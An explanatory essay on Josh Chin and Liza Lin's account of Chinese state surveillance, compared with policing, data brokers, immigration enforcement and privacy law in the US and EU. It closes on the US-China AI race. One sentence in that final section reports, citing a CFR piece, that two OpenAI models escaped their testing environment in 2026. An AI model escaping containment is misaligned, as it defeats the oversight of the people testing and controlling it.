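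The companies' usual defence is that they can't tell who ends up with their products, because the same chip can run a video game or a police camera system. Lin agrees that tracking the chips is difficult. When the U.S. restricted one Nvidia chip in 2022, she found several sellers offering it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. But she called the defence "a bit of a cop-out" because companies could still try to find out. Some of the government contracts she read specified particular Intel or Nvidia chips, and she found American companies marketing their chips to Chinese police. Those companies knew that police were potential customers, though they may not have known what the police would do with the chips.

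Chin holds governments partly responsible. According to Intelligence Squared's summary of his talk, he argued that Western governments encouraged these sales, hoping that economic and scientific engagement would lead to political reform in China.

### Chin's examples from the United States

Chin said the main reason for the book was to help people in democracies learn from China's example. A conversation he overheard at JFK airport, on his way back from reporting on American surveillance, reminded him why this might be useful. A woman in front of him in the security line said the stories she had read about China sounded crazy. Her husband replied that if you haven't done anything wrong, you have nothing to worry about, which Chin had also heard from people in China.

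He answers that such systems make life easier only while you behave as the people running them want. He told Gaslit Nation about city residents in China who live comfortably until the government knocks down their homes and pays them less than the market rate. When they start petitioning for the rest of the money, the surveillance that had made their lives convenient works against them.

The American case Chin reported most closely concerned an attempted theft in New York. According to The Appeal's *Is This The Guy?*, a man tried to steal a package of socks from a department store in February 2018 and pulled out a box cutter when a security officer confronted him. A detective obtained stills from the store's cameras, and police ran them through facial-recognition software. They charged a man whom The Appeal calls Andre. Prosecutors said the technology was not central to the case, but Andre's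 lawyers said it was the only basis for arresting him. The police refused to disclose how the software worked, saying in part that this would reveal another company's trade secrets.

The court never settled the argument. On the day the trial was due to start, prosecutors reduced the charge from a felony to a misdemeanour, The Appeal reports. In a question to Chin and Lin, Chan described the case as a lawsuit over the wrongful conviction of an innocent man, which goes further than The Appeal's account. The case does show how hard it can be for a defendant to challenge a match. Chin told The China Project that police like facial recognition because it shifts responsibility from them to a machine.

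He also told Democracy Paradox that American authorities were trying to use facial recognition to track people at protests, but he did not name a case. In states that have banned abortion, he said, police can ask companies such as Google who has searched for abortions or visited a clinic, or buy the information from data brokers. He first described this to The China Project as something police could do, then told Democracy Paradox in March 2023 that they were already making such requests. He added that if the U.S. passed strict gun laws, police could look for illegal buyers in the same way, so people who approve of one kind of search may be targets of another.

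Chinese law protects personal information from companies but lets the state have it for security reasons. Chin said the U.S. government made essentially the same case for the Patriot Act, which expanded its surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said the government argued that privacy was important but security was more so, and that it presented the measures as temporary.

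### The "whataboutism" objection

Kaiser Kuo suggested that some readers would accuse the book of sophisticated whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults), because its chapters on American police and suppliers might dilute criticism of what China has done in Xinjiang. Chin replied that a full picture of China's system had to include its attractions and the American technology in it.

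That justifies the chapter on suppliers better than the one on New York. Readers learn little about how China's system works from the case of a man accused of stealing socks in the Bronx. Chin gave a more complete answer in *A warning from China's surveillance state*, an interview with Selinger for the Boston Globe. He said these technologies deserve scrutiny wherever governments use them, and that the United States, unlike China, has safeguards such as courts and independent media. Americans can see in China what could happen if they let those safeguards deteriorate.

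Some writers use American surveillance to excuse China's. *The future of surveillance tech is already here*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, describes Chinese citizens as enjoying public safety in exchange for some privacy, and Americans as facing an increasingly unchecked state. Chin's comparison doesn't excuse China's surveillance, because it works as a warning only if what China has done is wrong.

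### What courts, the press, elections and local bans change

Chin's position therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. Lin told Barboza, for example, that American police need a judge's approval to get a suspect's data from a technology company, whereas Chinese police need only a senior officer's signature. But Chin's point about data brokers shows that American police can avoid this requirement by buying some of the same information.

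Courts can also force police to explain their methods. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors in criminal cases must disclose any use of facial recognition, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). New York police had refused to give Andre's lawyers this kind of information. The ruling covers only one state, though, and disclosure in a criminal case comes after the arrest. Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland when police arrested her on a Maryland warrant. She spent months in jail before prosecutors in three counties dropped the charges, according to a letter from her lawyers at the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group. Yu and Wessler, also of the ACLU, write that a false facial-recognition match led police to her, and count her as the fourteenth person in the United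 States wrongfully arrested because of such a match.

Press freedom is a clearer difference between China and democracies. In 2022 someone obtained personal information on nearly a billion people from a Shanghai police database. Chin and Lin told Tiezzi (2023), in *Josh Chin and Liza Lin on China's Domestic Surveillance*, that the theft was hardly mentioned in Chinese state media or online. In the United States, the Washington Post found at least 62 cases of police officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing licence-plate readers to spy on people, including girlfriends and former wives. Newspapers in China could not have published a similar investigation of the police.

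Elections help if they produce politicians who question surveillance. Lin, who lives in Singapore, told Gaslit Nation that police there had used data from a Covid check-in system to investigate a murder, although the government had introduced the system for public health. The public found out only after an opposition politician asked about it in parliament. Elections alone are not enough, as Uganda shows, and they least protect people who cannot vote, such as the immigrants some American systems track.

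Local bans are easy to get around. Chin noted that some American cities and states had banned facial recognition while others embraced it. In Fargo, North Dakota, the police chief said his department did not use AI facial recognition and would not have allowed it. But police in neighbouring West Fargo had bought their own software, which picked out Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match for a woman withdrawing money with a fake military ID. They passed her name to the Fargo police, who arrested her, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

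### American surveillance in 2025 and 2026

The more recent American developments are not Chin's own examples, but they do provide a test of his warning.

Licence-plate readers have become one of the largest surveillance networks in the United States. R Street Institute's *America Is Building a Surveillance State Like China's* (2026), an opinion piece by Steven Greenhut, says that more than 120,000 cameras from one company, Flock Safety, log and share people's movements in the country without a warrant. Despite its title, the piece concedes that America "isn't there yet". Los Angeles police have paused their contract with Flock, mainly because of concerns about sharing information with federal agencies. The company says that police should use its products only with strict privacy and accountability measures.

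Immigration enforcement raises the issue of data fusion, which means pooling records from many sources. The American software company Palantir has worked since 2011 with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, defended this work in a New York Times interview summarised in Working Immigrants' *Palantir's immigration work* (2025). He said the software connects records the government already has, such as border encounters and benefit applications, and does not collect new information.

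That defence is weaker than it sounds because, in Chin's account, combining records is also what made Xinjiang's data platform so powerful. Someone who gives an address to a health programme may not expect immigration officers to see it, even if no official collects anything new. In January 2026 an article listed on Fortune's *Surveillance* page reported questions about a tool linked to Palantir and ICE that tracked data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to find people to arrest. Oversight inside the government may also be weak. A critic told Tech Policy Press that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had no meaningful civil rights agencies.

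Lin told Barboza that China stood out for the concentration of data in the hands of one entity, while in the U.S. different companies and agencies each held their own. But Chinese agencies often fail to share data too, and she and Chin told Tiezzi that China was still "one huge archipelago of data islands". If American agencies connect their records, they remove part of the difference Lin described. They still have nothing like the Chinese state's access to what people buy, whom they know and what they say to their friends.

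The United States is not a surveillance state by Chin's definition, because mass data collection is not a core part of how it governs the whole population. Its immigration enforcement looks more like his description of Israel's tracking of Palestinians. For the people subject to that enforcement, life may not be much different from life in a surveillance state.

Chin told Selinger in 2022 that two years earlier he would have ruled out the U.S. becoming more like China. After watching American democracy weaken, he thought some form of "techno-authoritarianism" could take hold there, though it would probably look different from China's. The developments of 2025 and 2026 make that warning more plausible, particularly for immigrants. But reporters, lawyers and courts exposed many of them, and in Los Angeles public objections helped persuade the police to pause.

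## What Chin thinks democracies should do

Chin mainly recommends that democracies work out what they believe about surveillance technology and offer an alternative to the way China uses it. He told The China Project that state surveillance was here to stay, so the alternative has to be a vision of life with these technologies. He also has more practical advice for Americans, who he says should press for a privacy law and vote with the issue in mind.

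### An alternative vision

Chin thinks China benefits from having a simple message. He told CBS News that Beijing presents the technology to other governments as improving security and some parts of daily life, and says they should all be free to use it as they like. Democracies have no agreed reply. He told Mercy Kuo that the European Union had decided to put privacy first, while the United States was "mired in confusion". He also told CBS News that many people feel there will be no compelling democratic alternative until the United States takes part.

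Chin holds Silicon Valley partly responsible. Its companies argue that the free flow of information made their innovations possible, and that the benefits justify exploiting personal data. They also lobby hard against regulation, which many Americans already dislike.

Chin doesn't want democracies to reject the technology outright. He told Barboza that Americans tend to dismiss it as all bad without weighing its costs and benefits, which leaves authoritarian governments more room to shape how it is used. He and Lin learned of one benefit in Hangzhou, where traffic cameras helped ambulances reach hospital faster. A democracy might keep a system like that but bar police from searching its footage without a warrant.

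That example is not Chin's, and he is rarely so specific. He doesn't say which uses democracies should ban, how long police should keep footage, or when they should need a judge's permission. His comparison is also a little unfair to democracies. China's message is simple because it sets no limits on governments. A democratic alternative would need rules on who may watch whom and for what purpose, and elected governments will disagree about those rules.

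### Privacy laws, votes and passwords

When Gaslit Nation asked how people could protect themselves, Chin said that a government determined to break into someone's devices can do it, but even with AI it has limited resources, so it helps to make the job a nuisance. He suggested using a password manager, having sensitive conversations on encrypted apps, and finding out which surveillance systems operate nearby. He admitted that much of this was more relevant to journalists than to other people.

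Chin said the most powerful thing Americans could do was lobby their lawmakers for privacy legislation, because only legislation could ultimately solve the problem. On The China Project's podcast, he urged people to think about how surveillance affects them and vote accordingly, citing police access to abortion data as an example.

This depends on voters caring about privacy, and while promoting the book Chin was astonished by how little some people thought about it. In August 2023 he saw some hope in the argument over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Americans who worried about what the Chinese government might learn from the app had begun to discuss what their own technology companies collected, and whether the United States needed universal privacy rules.

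He is more doubtful about changing China. Surveillance is a huge priority for the Communist Party, and he told The China Project that he didn't know how much power any individual had to affect it. But he thinks publicity can help. The camps in Xinjiang looked permanent when he saw them, but in 2019 the authorities began releasing some detainees and closing some camps. Chin told Gaslit Nation he believed foreign attention had contributed, though he accepted that nobody could know what would have happened without it.

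His evidence from individual prisoners is more direct. Although publicity did not free them, several Chinese activists and dissidents told him that their conditions in prison had improved when they were in the news, with better food or a softer pillow.

### China: strict rules for companies

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Chin told Democracy Paradox that on paper it was one of the strictest in the world, probably second only to Europe's. He and Lin attribute the law partly to public anger at technology companies.

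One of the companies was Qihoo, which sold cheap internet-connected home security cameras and ran a website, Water Droplet Livestream, that showed footage from them. According to Chin, the default setting was public, and many owners probably didn't realise that strangers could watch their homes, shops or yoga studios. The artist Xu Bing downloaded huge amounts of the footage and made a feature film from it. Chin at first saw the site as proof that Chinese people didn't care about privacy.

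Then a young woman came across the site and wrote a furious post about it, pointing out that some cameras showed young girls in dance classes. The post went viral, and Qihoo shut the site down within a couple of weeks.

Chin and other reporters in China expected the censors to suppress this kind of anger. Instead, state media joined in and attacked companies for mishandling people's data. Chin calls this "political jiu-jitsu". The government took the public's side and defined privacy as protection from companies, which left its own access to data out of the discussion. Lin noted that state television publicised leaks from companies but not the one from the Shanghai police.

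Kaiser Kuo suggested that fear was also a factor, since criticising a company is safer than criticising the police. If he is right, the lack of public complaints about government surveillance is weak evidence of what people privately think of it.

The law makes the same distinction. Lin gave the example of estate agents who scanned the faces of people entering a showroom to decide how to pitch a flat to them. The law protects people from this and also makes government agencies responsible for preventing leaks. But state security agencies can still take whatever data they want and don't have to disclose what they take. Lin thinks the party had a practical reason to pass the law, because even a government that holds no elections has to worry about large protests. With the law, the party could satisfy the public without giving up any power.

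China added specific rules on facial recognition in June 2025. They generally require businesses to offer another way of verifying identity, and they ban facial-recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security, which is the reason police give for installing them.

### The United States: limits on searches but not on purchases

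American law has roughly the opposite gap. Chin told Democracy Paradox that the U.S. had no overarching privacy law. He said the nearest thing to one was the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, which he called "a very limited right". That protection restrains the government but not companies.

It also leaves room for the police to buy data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. The ruling did not address data brokers, which sell similar records collected by apps, and some federal agencies have argued that they need no warrant to buy what anyone else can buy.

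Congress has tried to deal with both problems. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor bill failed in 2024. In April of that year the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain, but the Senate did not consider it. The United States still appears to have neither a general privacy law nor a federal ban on such purchases.

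States have filled some of the gaps. About 20 have passed general consumer privacy laws, which mostly regulate companies. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying certain data instead of getting a warrant. Facial recognition still has only the patchwork of state and local rules that Chin described in 2022.

The TikTok debate led to legislation, though not the kind Chin hoped for. In April 2024 Congress ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and prohibited data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other "foreign adversaries". In most states, brokers can still sell the same data, including records of people's movements, to the local police.

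### The European Union: a ban with exceptions

In 2022 Chin told The China Project that a draft EU law would ban real-time surveillance by governments, "or maybe by anyone". The draft contained exceptions, and so does the law it became, the AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the act has forbidden police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, that is, to match people's faces against a database as they pass a camera.

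Police may still use the technology to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. And they may use it to search for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass its own law allowing such uses, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

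Like China's privacy law, the AI Act does not cover national security, although European security agencies answer to independent courts. The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage. European police could run stills from a shop's camera through facial-recognition software, as New York police did in the case of the stolen socks, without breaking the ban. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and sets other conditions for their use. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

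Despite its exceptions, the Act is the clearest example so far of what Chin asked democracies to do. It limits the technology without banning it entirely, and it specifies when the benefits justify using it. Chin also told CBS News that Britain was restraining facial recognition, but Britain has since moved toward wider use. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more police vans equipped to scan faces in the street.

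### Lin's proposals

Lin's proposals are more concrete than Chin's. She told Gaslit Nation that people who see new surveillance cameras should ask why they are there, what the police use the data for and how long they keep it. Ideally, she said, an agency independent of the police would check every year how officers use these systems and whether the systems work.

She also wants countries to agree on global standards for technologies such as AI-enabled cameras, and to include China in the discussions. She told The China Project that China wanted to be a responsible global player, and that the lack of accepted rules had allowed it to experiment. Kaiser Kuo was not optimistic, because the U.S. and China led the world in these technologies but were barely talking to each other. If Chin is right that Beijing wants every government to be free to use surveillance as it sees fit, Beijing will probably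 argue for standards that permit almost anything.

Her other proposals concern American technology in Chinese surveillance systems. Kaiser Kuo asked whether it made sense to stop Nvidia from selling China the chips used in these systems, since they also have many innocent uses.

Lin agreed that this made enforcement harder than it had been for military equipment and supercomputers, whose buyers were easier to identify. But she said she wanted companies to know their end customers better, not to keep every Nvidia chip out of China. She also wanted the U.S. to spend more on enforcement and reach agreements with its allies, because a Chinese surveillance company that can't buy from America can often buy through Europe or another middleman.

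The facial-recognition company SenseTime is an example of how easily a company can get around the rules. The U.S. put its Beijing subsidiary on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires American suppliers to get a licence, but SenseTime said its other subsidiaries could still buy American chips. At the end of 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in its Hong Kong entity, but the company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange was registered in the Cayman Islands, and Americans still invested in it. Lin told Barboza that the sanctions still sent a clear message that the U.S. did not support what was happening in Xinjiang.

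In October 2022 Washington went further and cut China off from the most advanced chips, partly to slow the growth of digital surveillance. By August 2023 Lin thought this had held back Chinese AI, since companies were rationing their chips, buying on the black market or combining older ones. But the controls are likely to slow China's most advanced AI more than they weaken police surveillance, because China's cameras were already in place and recognising a face takes far less computing power than training a leading language model.

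### The "AI Cold War"

When Chin returned to the subject of AI in late 2025, competition over those advanced models had become his main theme. In the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Frederick Kempe quotes the Journal's "AI Cold War" article, which he credits to Chin and Raffaele Huang. Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* reproduces long extracts from it.

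Chin and Huang argue that fear drives both countries as much as hope. Americans worry that China's "authoritarian AI" will erode their lead in technology. Beijing believes that if it falls behind, the U.S. will find it easier to stop China from regaining its place as a great power. As a result, they write, leaders are setting aside concerns about the dangers of powerful models, including disinformation and superintelligent systems whose goals conflict with human values. The two countries will struggle to cooperate even where they share an interest, such as keeping extremists from using AI to build biological weapons.

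They quote Paul Triolo, a former U.S. government analyst, who calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy because neither side can trust the other to observe limits. Chris McGuire, who helped design the U.S. chip controls, says the U.S. leads by months, not years.

Chin discussed the race on two Wall Street Journal podcasts. According to the Journal's summary of the first, he thought China was behind in some key areas but catching up quickly in the race to create superintelligence. In the second, he explained China's strategy. The Journal wrote in its description of that episode that "some worry" the race will loosen safety regulations, but did not say whether Chin is one of them. The article is therefore the firmest evidence of his view on safety.

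The article describes the situation in late 2025, and safety has since become harder to ignore. In 2026, OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Chin and Huang's warning is about powerful AI models, not police cameras. The AI race with China could also weaken the case for limiting surveillance at home, though this is an inference and not Chin's claim. As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that the U.S. would fall behind China if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The more lawmakers fear losing to China, the more persuasive they may find this argument.

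Some people reject the idea behind the race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, says it is "complete BS" that China would carry on at full speed and win if America slowed down. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* also challenges the Cold War comparison on many grounds. But if Triolo is right, the race can be dangerous even without a sound basis, because each side will speed up as long as it expects the other to.

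The AI race with China, even if real, is a poor reason to avoid regulating surveillance. Chinese companies are already subject to what Chin considers one of the world's strictest privacy laws, at least on paper. Requiring American police to get a warrant before buying someone's location records would barely slow an American AI lab.
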